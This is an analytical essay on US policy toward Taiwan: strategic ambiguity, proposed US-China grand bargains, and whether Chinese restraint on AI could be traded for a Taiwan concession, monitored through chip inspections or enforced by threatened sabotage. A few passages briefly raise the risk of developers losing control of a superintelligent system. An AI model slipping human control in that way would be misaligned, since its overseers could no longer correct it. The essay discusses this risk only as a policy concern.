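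A simple calculation shows how ambiguity about whether the United States would fight could restrain both China and Taiwan. Let q be the probability, as both see it, that the United States would fight. Suppose that China would gain 50 from attacking if the United States stayed out and lose 100 if it fought. China then attacks only if q is below one third. Suppose also that Taiwan would gain 30 from declaring independence with American protection and lose 70 without it. Taiwan then declares independence only if q is above 0.7. Any value in between deters both, but a clear promise to fight would raise q above that range and free Taiwan to declare independence, while a clear refusal would lower q below it and free China to attack.

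A concession on Taiwan changes q, the probability that Beijing assigns to the United States defending the island. If a halt in arms sales lowered q from 0.5 to 0.3, it would invite the attack it was meant to make less likely. If q fell by the same amount from 0.65, to 0.45, Beijing would still be deterred. Nobody can observe the true probability, not even the president whose decision it describes, so American officials can't know how much they can concede before deterrence fails. Ambiguity also depends on Beijing and Taipei reading the same signals in the same way, because neither would hold back if Beijing put the probability at 0.2 and Taipei put it at 0.8.

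A conditional promise could deter both Beijing and Taipei more strongly than a vague one with a single middling q. The United States would be very likely to fight after an unprovoked attack and very unlikely to fight after a declaration of independence. This is the best theoretical case for saying that the United States "opposes" independence, because the word would lower the chance of American help only if Taipei had acted first. Its value is small if, as the Heritage Foundation argues, Taipei has no plans to declare independence. It also depends on agreement about what counts as provocation, and the Anti-Secession Law lets Beijing use force even without provocation.

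Ambiguity suits a dispute over an indivisible issue because it doesn't require the parties to divide anything. Beijing can go on claiming the whole island, Taipei can go on governing it, and Washington can avoid choosing between them. An explicit trade would remove some of that ambiguity, because both sides would have to write down what the United States had given up, and China would want the text to be clear.

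## The case for and against a grand bargain over Taiwan

Bargaining theory helps identify when one concession would lead to the next, but it doesn't settle what the United States should ask for in return. Charles Glaser, a political scientist at George Washington University, has given the fullest answer. He first proposed backing away from Taiwan's defence in a 2011 *Foreign Affairs* essay, and made the complete case in *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?*, a 2015 article in *International Security*. He proposes that the United States end its commitment to defend the island against a Chinese attack. In return, China would peacefully settle its disputes in the South China and East China Seas and officially accept the American military role in East Asia. Glaser doesn't mention AI or semiconductors in the article.

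### Why Glaser would end the commitment

Glaser starts from an optimistic view of great-power rivalry. As a defensive realist, he thinks states can often make themselves secure without threatening one another. In his view, the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons protect the United States and China from each other so well that China's rise need not end in war. He therefore thinks that removing one or two specific quarrels could make a large difference. If conflict were inevitable, concessions would have to be enormous and would probably achieve little.

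He also thinks that Taiwan is a secondary American interest, though not an insignificant one. He assumes that Washington keeps its alliances with Japan and South Korea and its forces in the region, and he judges each policy by whether it preserves peace among the major powers there. Jennifer Kavanagh, a defence analyst, makes a similar argument in a paper for Brookings (2026). She writes that Taiwan's autonomy is good for the United States but not necessary to protect core American interests. She cites Elbridge Colby, now a senior Pentagon official, who said at his confirmation hearing that Taiwan was "very important" but not an "existential" interest.

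Colby's distinction settles less than Kavanagh suggests, because governments often fight for interests that fall short of survival. In another paper in Brookings' *Cross-Strait crossroads* series, David Sacks starts from the premise that the United States has a vital interest in preventing any rival from dominating Asia. Glaser would agree, but they disagree about whether holding Taiwan would make it easier for China to dominate Asia.

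Glaser argues that the commitment to Taiwan feeds the rivalry, partly because it could draw the United States into a war. That could happen even if Taipei had provoked the war, because it might be unclear who was to blame and the pressure to help would be strong either way. Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* puts the possible toll at tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths for each combatant and dozens of warships lost on each side, with a cost to the world economy that could reach tens of trillions of dollars.

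The commitment also makes Beijing suspicious of everything else Washington does. Glaser quotes Chinese scholars who see American arms sales as proof that the United States wants to keep China divided and tied down. The commitment also drives a naval competition far from Taiwan. China imports much of its oil by sea and fears that the US Navy would cut off those shipments during a war over the island. It therefore wants to control sea lanes that the United States now controls, and no weapon or technical arrangement can let both navies control them at once. Glaser argues that China would have much less reason to compete for these sea lanes if a war over Taiwan were unlikely.

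### What China would have to give

The territory that Glaser wants China to compromise on is tiny. The Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims as the Diaoyu, cover about 7 square kilometres. The 230 or so features of the Spratlys, in the South China Sea, cover about 5. Oil, gas and national feeling have made them matter far more than their size suggests. Ideally, Glaser would like the claimants to turn the disputed places into a maritime preserve under international control and share the resources. He would also accept joint management, or a deal on resources that postponed the question of sovereignty indefinitely.

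These concessions would settle some disputes that could draw in American forces, but Glaser wants them mainly as a test of China's aims. Beijing values Taiwan far more than the islands, and its claim to the Senkakus dates only from 1970, so a government that wanted little besides Taiwan should be willing to compromise on the rest. Agreement would also show that China's leaders could overrule the army and nationalist opinion when enough was at stake. A second test would be whether China officially accepted American alliances. Accepting them would hurt China's leaders politically at home, and refusing would suggest that they want the United States out of the region.

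How much Washington could learn from these tests depends on how an ambitious China would respond. Suppose American officials think China's aims are equally likely to be limited or ambitious. Suppose also that a China with limited aims would accept the bargain 60% of the time and an ambitious one 20% of the time. If China accepted, the chance that its aims were limited would rise to

0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%,

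and if it refused, the chance would fall to 33%. But an ambitious China might sign in order to get the United States out of the way in Taiwan, planning to reopen the island disputes later. If it accepted half the time, China's agreement would raise the chance of limited aims only from 50% to 55%. The test works only if the Chinese concessions are hard to take back, and a statement accepting American alliances is easier to take back than a handover of islands.

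A refusal would be hard to interpret too, because Beijing doesn't think it should have to give anything up for Taiwan. It regards the island as Chinese territory and American support for it as interference in China's domestic affairs. In its view, ending that support would correct a wrong and wouldn't entitle the United States to anything in return, least of all other territory that China also considers its own. A China with limited aims might refuse the bargain for this reason alone, or because it expected to get Taiwan eventually without conceding anything. Pacific Forum's *Trading away Taiwan is no bargain for the USA*, a reply to Glaser from a foreign-policy institute in Honolulu, suggests that the idea probably appeals less in Beijing than in Washington.

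Glaser's fallback makes the test even less useful. He writes that if China made clear that agreement was impossible, the United States could still give up its commitment unilaterally. But by his own reasoning, a refusal suggests that China wants more than Taiwan, which is when a unilateral concession would be most dangerous. The fallback makes sense only if American officials could tell that China had refused for some less worrying reason, such as nationalist feeling about the Senkakus. If Beijing knew about the fallback, its obvious strategy would be to refuse the bargain and wait for the concession.

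Glaser calls the choice "a close call" between the grand bargain, a unilateral end to the commitment, and the Obama administration's policy of strengthening American alliances and forces in Asia. He thinks ending the commitment unilaterally might have been best before about 2008, but he changed his mind as China became more assertive. In 2012 it used patrol ships to prevail over the Philippines at Scarborough Shoal, and in 2013 it declared an air defence zone over part of the East China Sea. Given this behaviour, China seemed too likely to mistake a unilateral concession for weakness. He warns that even a unilateral slowdown in American arms sales could send the wrong signal. The delay of the $14 billion arms package looks like that kind of step. If it became clear that China meant to push the United States out of Asia, Glaser would keep roughly the existing policy.

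### Whether China would stop at Taiwan

Many critics think China would accept the concession and then ask for more. James Holmes and Toshi Yoshihara of the US Naval War College replied to the 2011 essay that governments had often tried to buy peace with land, "with ephemeral results at best" (Taipei Times, 2011). A commentary in the same newspaper a day earlier claimed that China still sees itself as the Middle Kingdom, to which other countries should pay tribute (Taipei Times, 2011). This claim is weak evidence that China would ask for more, because someone who believed it would expect unlimited demands whatever China did.

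Specialists disagree about whether China wants to dominate East Asia. Glaser cites Aaron Friedberg, who argues that China's leaders do want this, which would require them to recover Taiwan and push the United States out of the region. Glaser also cites Michael Swaine, who found no conclusive evidence of such a goal in Chinese documents or actions. Glaser thinks that dominance would add little to China's security and that pursuing it would be dangerous, but he accepts that China might want it for status.

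He calls the objection about further demands powerful. If Washington gave way on one dispute in East Asia, Beijing could reasonably expect it to give way on others, especially if Chinese leaders believed their growing strength had caused the first retreat. He would therefore insist on Chinese concessions in return, which would show that the United States was still willing to run risks if China gave nothing. He would also send more forces to protect Japan. China would normally see this build-up as a threat, but he expects it to object less once those forces no longer stood between it and Taiwan.

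A related objection is that China could sign the bargain, grow stronger and then break it. Glaser replies that this commitment problem arises only if China wants more than the bargain gives it, because a China with limited aims would have no reason to break the deal however strong it became. That is correct, but it makes the argument depend on China's aims, which Washington doesn't know. He also claims that neither the bargain nor its collapse would greatly damage the credibility of American promises to allies. This is hard to reconcile with his warning, earlier in the same article, that the concession might convince Beijing that it could get the United States to leave East Asia altogether.

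The bargain might also make later demands harder to resist. Taiwan helps the United States detect Chinese submarines as they pass from the shallow waters near China's coast into the deep Philippine Sea, where American aircraft carriers would operate in a war. Glaser accepts that Chinese control of the island would make this harder, but he expects the loss to be modest because China has other ways to threaten the carriers, such as anti-ship missiles. Pacific Forum finds this unconvincing and adds that bases on Taiwan would extend air cover for the Chinese navy. Glaser notes that little sustained analysis of the island's military value is public, so his estimate is tentative. If it is too low, the bargain could strengthen China more than he expects and make its demands less likely to stop.

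Another common reply to Glaser was that Taiwan was no longer the main source of tension. In 2015, relations between Taipei and Beijing had been improving for seven years, and the disputes at sea looked more urgent. That reply is less convincing now, because official dialogue across the strait has stopped, Chinese forces exercise around the island regularly, and Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan when they met in September and November 2026. War is now more likely, so a successful bargain that might prevent it would be more valuable. But China is also readier to exploit an unsuccessful bargain, which makes a failed attempt more dangerous.

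### Whether Taiwan is Washington's to trade

Holmes and Yoshihara also called the bargain "morally bankrupt". Glaser agrees that it would put the freedoms of 23 million people at risk. He writes in the 2015 article that China's government "might be unwilling" to accept Taiwan's political institutions and personal freedoms, and in a Belfer Center policy brief that summer, *Time for a U.S.-China Grand Bargain*, that it would likely be unwilling to accept them fully. But he thinks the United States should defend such values only when the risk to its own security is comparatively small.

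Evidence about China can't settle that question. But Glaser's accounting is incomplete even for readers who share his priorities. It includes the American interest in promoting democracy abroad but not what the people of Taiwan would themselves lose. Someone who counted those losses directly would support the bargain only if it prevented a war that was otherwise very likely. The people of Taiwan would also suffer most in such a war, so counting their losses does not automatically favour keeping the commitment.

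Paal (2011), in *Accommodation Will Not Work*, objected that Glaser had assumed the people of Taiwan would have no say. Douglas Paal, a former unofficial American representative in Taipei, pointed out that over eight administrations US policy had come to require Taiwanese assent to any settlement with China. He also warned that the bargain could cause the war it was supposed to prevent. If the Taiwanese rejected it, Taipei might declare independence in desperation, and Beijing, under pressure from nationalists at home, might rush to seize the island.

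Glaser's 2015 article describes a similar danger. If the United States changed its policy in stages, he writes, Taipei might move towards independence while still expecting American help, just as Beijing was ceasing to expect the United States to provide it. He sets the problem aside to establish first whether the bargain is desirable at all. But if negotiating a bargain could start a war, that risk affects whether the bargain is desirable.

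Paal argues that China should instead be the first to reduce its forces, because its deployments opposite Taiwan start the cycle. When China deploys more forces there, Taipei asks for weapons, Washington sells them, and Beijing treats the sale as a provocation. Taiwan would give up nothing if China reduced its forces, and the reduction would be easy to observe. But Beijing might see little reason to go first while power is shifting in its favour. Glaser cites that shift as one reason a grand bargain would probably not benefit the two sides equally. Leif-Eric Easley and Patricia Kim responded to Glaser in *Grand Bargain or Bad Idea* (Easley, Kim and Glaser, 2016), published in *International Security*.

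### What chips add to the cost

Glaser describes Taiwan as an advanced industrial economy but leaves its industry out when he adds up what the United States would lose. That omission matters far more now. As Trump prepared for his May summit with Xi, the Wall Street Journal published *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026), which the Center for a New American Security republished. The article opposes treating Taiwan as one more agenda item alongside tariffs and fentanyl, because a country that wants to win the AI race can't let its main rival control the factories the race depends on.

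A rough calculation shows how this could change Glaser's answer. Suppose that keeping the commitment means a 10% chance of a war that would cost the United States 100, an average loss of 10. Suppose that without the commitment the United States would stay out of any war, but China would have a 30% chance of taking the island. Even if China gave nothing in return, ending the commitment would leave the United States better off as long as losing Taiwan cost it less than

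10 ÷ 0.3 = 33,

or about a third of the cost of the war. If Taiwan's chips raised the cost of losing it to 40, the United States would do better to keep the commitment. If new factories elsewhere later reduced the cost to 20, it would do better to end it. The probabilities are invented, and Glaser and his critics would disagree about them as well. But the example shows that someone could have agreed with him in 2015, disagree with him today and agree again once enough advanced chips come from Arizona.

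The Journal article is convincing about the large concession Glaser proposes, although his bargain would not hand Taiwan to China. It would remove one obstacle to a Chinese attack, but Taiwan's own forces, the losses China would suffer in an invasion and the risk of sanctions would remain. The argument barely applies to a change of wording, which would not give China control of any factory. It also doesn't justify keeping the US commitment to Taiwan if that makes a war much more likely, because a war would probably cut off the chips too.

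### The newer proposals

The most prominent recent call for a grand bargain comes from Wu Xinbo, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai. His article, *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China* (Wu, 2025), appeared in *Foreign Affairs* on 31 December 2025. Wu asks for much less on Taiwan than Glaser would give, since he does not call for an end to the American commitment or to arms sales. He wants Washington to tell Taipei to "stand down" and to use its leverage to prevent any overt move towards independence, such as a change to Taiwan's constitution. He also wants the United States to reaffirm that it would accept any settlement acceptable to both sides. In return, Beijing would make "a good-faith effort" to curtail its military activities around the island.

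Some of this is already American policy, since Washington has long said that it would accept a peaceful settlement that both sides wanted. Actively restraining Taipei would be new, and would come close to the pressure that Reagan assured Taiwan the United States would not apply. In Huang and Gorin's report, *Foreign Affairs Op-Ed Floats US-China 'Grand Bargain' on Taiwan*, Arthur Wang of the Taiwan NextGen Foundation called the proposal an unequal trade that would change the status quo and said that Beijing was testing the waters. Wu's terms are uneven in one respect, because he names specific things for Washington to do but has China promise only an effort, with no number of flights or exercises to judge it by.

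Wu moves towards some of Glaser's conditions. He writes that China should clarify its claims in the South China Sea, stop using its military superiority to expand control there and show more flexibility in talks with its neighbours. He also writes that China cannot drive the United States out of East Asia entirely. But that is one scholar's opinion about what China can do, and Glaser's test requires the Chinese government to accept that the United States will stay.

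Wu's bargain covers technology separately from Taiwan. The United States would loosen its export controls and remove civilian companies such as Huawei from its trade blacklist, and China would show restraint in limiting its own exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. Wu would start with these economic issues to build trust for the harder talks on security. He mentions AI only in a list of threats that the two governments should discuss, along with nuclear, space and cyber weapons, and he proposes no limit on Chinese AI.

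American researchers had proposed a more modest set of steps two months earlier in RAND's *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025). RAND is a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, and it promoted the report in its newsletter of 16 October. According to The Wire's *The many blunders of Trump's China policy*, RAND withdrew the report within a couple of days of publishing it. On its website, RAND says only that it did so "for further review", and as of July 2026 it had not reissued the report. The findings therefore can't be cited as RAND's current position, though the withdrawal does not show that they were wrong.

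In the report, copies of which still circulate, Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain propose making waiting attractive to Beijing while keeping war "as hazardous and uncertain as possible". Under their proposal, the United States could say that it does not support Taiwan independence, seek permanent separation or oppose peaceful unification. China could reaffirm that it prefers peaceful means and would use force only in the most extreme circumstances. As a bolder later step, they suggest that Washington use its influence to stop Taipei from raising tensions. They would keep the American commitment to Taiwan, and they treat deterrence and reassurance as parts of one strategy.

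Their proposals on AI are in a separate section on technology. Both countries would promise not to use AI-assisted cyberattacks in peacetime and would formalise an earlier understanding that kept AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Later they might work together to prevent a loss of human control over AI systems. In each case, China would limit itself in return for an equivalent American limit. Mazarr and colleagues do not propose offering a concession on Taiwan in exchange for Chinese restraint.

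A single grand deal may be less likely than a series of small, poorly defined ones. *Trump's Taiwan Gamble*, an essay in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, describes the danger as "incremental bargaining under duress". According to the essay, China only has to believe that measured pressure could get Washington to delay something or keep quiet in return for trade benefits or temporary calm. It need not be certain that the United States would abandon Taiwan. The American president might see each step as routine crisis management.

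Glaser and Wu also favour proceeding in stages, but through a different process. In Glaser's version, the United States might end arms sales while China stopped using force to advance its maritime claims, and Washington could return to its old policy if China broke its word. When concessions are improvised, nobody writes down what China must do in return, so nobody can show that it has failed to do it. The held arms package fits that pattern better than Glaser's, because Trump named nothing he wanted in return.

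### Taiwan for AI restraint

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal to trade a concession on Taiwan for Chinese AI restraint, though someone may have suggested one without attracting much notice, since people also discuss such ideas on forums and in private meetings. People who favor concessions on Taiwan mostly want to prevent a war or improve relations in general, and those who want China to limit its AI have usually looked for something else to offer.

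The most closely related plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from a group that earlier wrote a widely read forecast of an AI race. Its recommended course, Plan A, has the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries develop AI slowly and under supervision. The United States would therefore slow its own AI development in exchange for China doing the same.

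Taiwan matters to Plan A because of its factories. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a deal in which the two governments would require the few companies that can make AI chips, including TSMC, to sell only to licensed customers. Both countries would help to audit the sales and inspect the data centres. This would give Beijing a role in supervising Taiwan's most important company, which people in Taipei might well regard as a concession made without consulting them, even though Washington would not have to change its position on independence, arms or defence.

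A trade involving Taiwan would make most sense if China thought equal limits on AI development were unfair. If the United States is ahead when both countries slow down, the agreement could preserve its lead, and Beijing might ask for something extra. A concession on Taiwan would be worth more to Beijing than almost anything else Washington could offer. But Washington could instead offer chips or shared access to compute, which would address the imbalance directly. Wu's essay suggests Beijing wants these anyway. If Chinese leaders came to fear uncontrolled AI as much as American leaders did, they might not need compensation.

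Giving up Taiwan's defence would also weaken the agreement it was meant to secure. If China gained control of the island and its chip factories, the United States would lose much of its ability to monitor Chinese chip purchases and to cut off supplies after a violation. Changing only the wording of US policy on Taiwan would not have this effect, but China would probably offer much less in return.

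The deal might not last, either. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A puts its own chance of happening at only 3–15%, and the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at 48%. In the earlier example of a permanent concession worth 40 in exchange for restraint worth 60, the United States needed a two-thirds chance that China would keep its promise. With the 52% chance implied by that estimate, it would lose 8.8 on average. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because several years of restraint before a collapse could be very valuable if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

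## Whether Chinese restraint on AI could be promised and checked

The 52% is a guess, and Washington would have to make its own. That guess would depend on whether China could gain by cheating and whether American officials would find out in time to respond. They would also need to know how well the United States could do without a promise.

### Chip controls as the alternative to a promise

*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, a 2024 article in the *Journal of Chinese Political Science*, models the chip controls as a Stackelberg game, in which Washington moves first and China responds after seeing the move. Washington can set the strictness of the controls anywhere on a continuous scale, and it picks the level that leaves the United States best off given how China would respond. The article concludes that the United States can use its present lead in semiconductors to force difficult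 trade-offs on China.

The main attraction of the chip controls is that they require no promise from China, so Washington has nothing to verify. But as the leader in a Stackelberg game, Washington benefits from moving first only if it sticks to its move. If Beijing expects the rules to change, it will respond to the rules it expects. The rule changes since 2025 give China a reason to wait for better terms.

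A game with two players and one issue also leaves out Taiwan as a player. The island's factories make the chips, but its government makes no choices in the game, and China can respond only within the chip industry. Suppose that lenient controls are worth 6 to Washington and strict ones 8, because China's best response to strict controls is to build worse chips of its own. Washington chooses strict controls. Now suppose that China could also respond by putting pressure on Taiwan, that it would prefer to do so if the controls were strict, and that this would reduce Washington's payoff by 5. Strict controls would then be worth only 3, and Washington would do better with lenient ones. Washington's best choice therefore depends on whether Beijing would respond this way, which the game can't show.

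### Whether a race is worth winning

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, question whether the United States should want to race China to superintelligence. They say the case for racing rests on two assumptions: that superintelligence would give the country that built it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

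A country that was falling behind might start a preventive war by attacking its rival's data centres and chip factories. The United States could avoid this if China did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. The United States could try to keep its project secret, but the project would be too large to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Spying doesn't solve the problem either, because the United States has no lead to protect if China can steal its work, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

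The developers could also lose control of the system. An advantage over every other military and every other AI would probably require a very sudden jump in ability, which would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and voters.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, a country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If q is the chance that the other country is holding back, then holding back is better when

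10 × q > 2 × q + 1 × (1 − q),

which is true for any q above one in nine. Inspections would not have to be anywhere near perfect to provide that much confidence.

The low threshold depends on the assumption that racing alone is worth much less than joint restraint. If it were worth 12 instead of 2, no amount of confidence in the other side would make holding back worthwhile. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that might build anyway, because it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system but a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. Inspections that cut the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision.

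A Taiwan concession would add little if China would hold back on AI in its own interest once it was confident that the United States was doing the same. Washington would instead have to offer a limit on its own AI that China could verify.

### How long an agreement could last

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that cheating is tempting. He models a pause in AI development by two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The leader proposes an amount of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring, and each then either pauses or secretly continues. A country that catches the other in time can resume its own programme or keep waiting.

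| What one country gets | Katzke and Futerman | Gan |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 2.5 |
| It races and the other holds back | 2 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1.0 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0.6 |

The columns are in different units, so only the order within each column matters. In Gan's column, each country does best by racing while the other pauses, so neither will pause without monitoring.

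Gan calculates how much time the monitors need. A country that cheats gets a payoff of 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time, compared with 2.5 for complying. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32%. Gan assumes that monitors discover a secret programme at random, at a steady average rate. Monitors must therefore average 0.383 discoveries in the time available to have a 32% chance of making at least one.

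Monitoring also costs money. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, and in Gan's example a rate of one discovery a month would cost each of them 27. The highest rate that either will pay for is therefore 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 a month, or one discovery every 18 months. At that rate, reaching 0.383 takes

0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

An agreement can work only while a country that cheats would need at least 6.89 months to gain a decisive advantage. This period shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep installing chips while their models stay frozen. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that began two years into the pause would have 16 times as much as one that began on the first day. A follower that began cheating at the start of the pause would need 12 months to overtake the leader, compared with 8.61 months if it began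 after one year and 5.74 months after two. The time needed falls below the 6.89-month threshold in month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth.

The follower starts with 12 months, twice its lag, because it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader. As it closes the gap, it has less to learn and must rely on its own slower research. A more equal rival would leave less time to respond.

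| Situation | Time to respond at the start (months) | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, learning mostly from the leader | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, with equal compute and its own research | 4.4 | Never |
| Equal powers, where a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never |
| Equal powers, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
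| Equal powers, where an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

If the two countries are equal, one that cheats immediately takes the lead, so an agreement depends on how large a lead the cheater needs before the other can no longer respond. If a six-month lead is enough, no agreement works at Gan's monitoring cost. An American lead in compute therefore makes an agreement easier to enforce, which favors keeping the chip controls during negotiations. But a larger American lead can also make China less willing to comply. If the leader could expect 60% of the control over AI after an open race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from the pause, and the agreement would stop working in month 2.9.

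These dates depend heavily on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. The agreement would last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but could never start if it cost twice as much. Verified safety research by both countries would extend it to month 25.5. All these dates fall well short of the five-year pause in Plan A.

The standard for successful deterrence is also low. Cheating stops being worthwhile at a 32% chance of detection, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that chance to 10% would take about three and a half times as much initial monitoring as either country would pay for. But Gan counts overtaking the paused leader as a decisive success, even though in his simulation a leader that resumed on schedule would still reach the most advanced AI first.

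The threat to resume racing must also be credible. The more a government fears a race, the more it wants an agreement, but fear also makes its threat to race less credible. If a race carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, as in the scenario Gan takes his figures from, the leader would at first rather let the other side cheat than race. Its threat would become credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

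### Sabotage instead of inspection

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different kind of enforcement in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Each country would deter its rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt, with cyberattacks on AI projects or, if necessary, physical attacks on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after nuclear mutual assured destruction. China would not have to promise anything, so the United States would not have to concede anything in return.

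Sabotage still requires good information, because a country must find its rival's project, judge how close it is to success and act in time. The shrinking response time in Gan's model is therefore a problem for sabotage too. Governments may also disagree about what counts as a bid for dominance, whereas an agreement with written limits would at least define one. And a cyberattack that one side considers limited might look to the other like the start of a war.

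Katzke and Futerman treat such attacks mainly as a danger of racing, though they also suggest that fear of conflict might be enough to make countries keep an agreement. Taiwan makes the danger worse because most of the chip factories they list among the likely targets are on the island. A Chinese attack meant to stop an American AI project could therefore also be an attack on Taiwan. A concession on Taiwan would not remove China's reason to stop the project, and it might make such an attack look safer.

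### Reassuring the weaker side

China also has to worry about what the United States would do with a large lead in AI. Patell and Guest ask how Washington could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see two main obstacles. A penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The people in charge, or their aims, may also change once they have that power.

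For these reasons, they doubt that a sacrifice made in advance would reassure anyone. An aggressive United States would want to avoid a preventive war as much as a peaceful United States would, and it would have more to gain from getting through the dangerous period, so it would make the same sacrifice. They don't discuss Taiwan, but a permanent concession on Taiwan would be a sacrifice of this kind. Beijing would welcome it but learn little from it about how Washington would behave later.

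A penalty that applies only if Washington breaks its word would be more convincing. Patell and Guest suggest, for example, that the United States keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if Washington attacked a rival. Patell and Guest acknowledge that this is far outside current policy, and that a country with overwhelming power might take the chips back.

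They also suggest easier steps, such as giving Congress more say over a first strike and training American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. Each would be weak alone, but if Beijing already doubts that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, a modest increase in trust could be enough to prevent a war. American officials could use regular talks, such as the AI dialogue the two governments agreed to in September 2026, to learn whether Beijing believed them.

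### What inspectors could count

A treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, shows how much inspectors might need to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

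Large training runs use a lot of electricity and need thousands of specialised chips, which a few companies make. Governments could trace chip sales, compare them with the chips inspectors find, watch for large new buildings and study power use. They could also question employees, protect whistleblowers and demand inspections at short notice. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention the strongest precedents for such a system, because both combine legal duties with technical inspections.

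Scher and colleagues propose banning anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to complete a training run of the banned size. They would also be nearly impossible to detect by their power use, since at Nvidia's rated maximum of 700 watts a chip they would draw about 11 kilowatts before cooling.

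A larger hidden stock would be much more dangerous. If China had a million such chips and inspectors missed 1% of them, those 10,000 chips could complete the banned run in less than two and a half days. An industrial site might hide the 7 megawatts they would draw. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that the number of unmonitored chips matters more than their share of the total, and that inspectors have to find old chips as well as track new ones.

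Algorithms are harder to check because researchers can improve them without building anything visible. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, the 16 chips could do in under two months what would take them four years today. The draft therefore restricts research too. Checking compliance with those restrictions would rely on interviews, informants and intelligence work, which might be easier because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

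What inspectors could check would depend on what China had promised.

| Chinese promise | Possible evidence | How China could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Train no model above a set size | Chip records, power use, inspectors in data centres | Hidden chips, or one run spread over many small sites |
| Do no research on more powerful AI | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | A small team working in secret |
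| Use no AI in peacetime cyberattacks | Traces left by an attack | Hiding who carried it out or whether AI helped |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command | Access to military systems, which China would probably refuse | A software change |

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman, who cite this research, think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect than AI in general, because countries could keep it separate from ordinary military and commercial computing. That is doubtful while companies develop their most advanced models for commercial use. Inspectors who could tell whether a data centre was training a banned model might also learn a good deal about the permitted ones.

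### How an agreement would treat Taiwan

Any system for tracking advanced chips must include Taiwan, which makes most of them, but Beijing would object to any treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues base their solution on nuclear policy. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It also lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan make a similar declaration about AI and accept inspections on the same basis.

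This would get around the question of sovereignty, and the nuclear arrangement shows that it can work. But Taiwan would matter much more in an AI agreement, because it is a minor user of nuclear technology while TSMC is the most important supplier of AI chips. The draft gives the United States and China the first two seats on the council that would approve inspections at short notice, and each could veto its decisions. As under Plan A, Beijing would therefore help to supervise TSMC, while Taipei would have no seat.

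Another problem is that the draft's first article allows only parties to the treaty to own or operate factories that could make chips for superintelligence. If Taiwan were not a party, TSMC would need an exception. Beijing might propose that its own signature cover Taiwan, on the grounds that the island is part of China. Accepting that proposal would be a far larger concession on Taiwan than a change of wording, even though it would appear in a treaty about AI.

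### Whether chip controls help inspectors

The chip controls already provide some of what inspectors would need, since exporters must identify their customers and officials look for smuggled chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes turning such controls into a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that accepted inspections. This would give China a reason to cooperate unrelated to Taiwan policy, because it could buy chips if it let inspectors count them.

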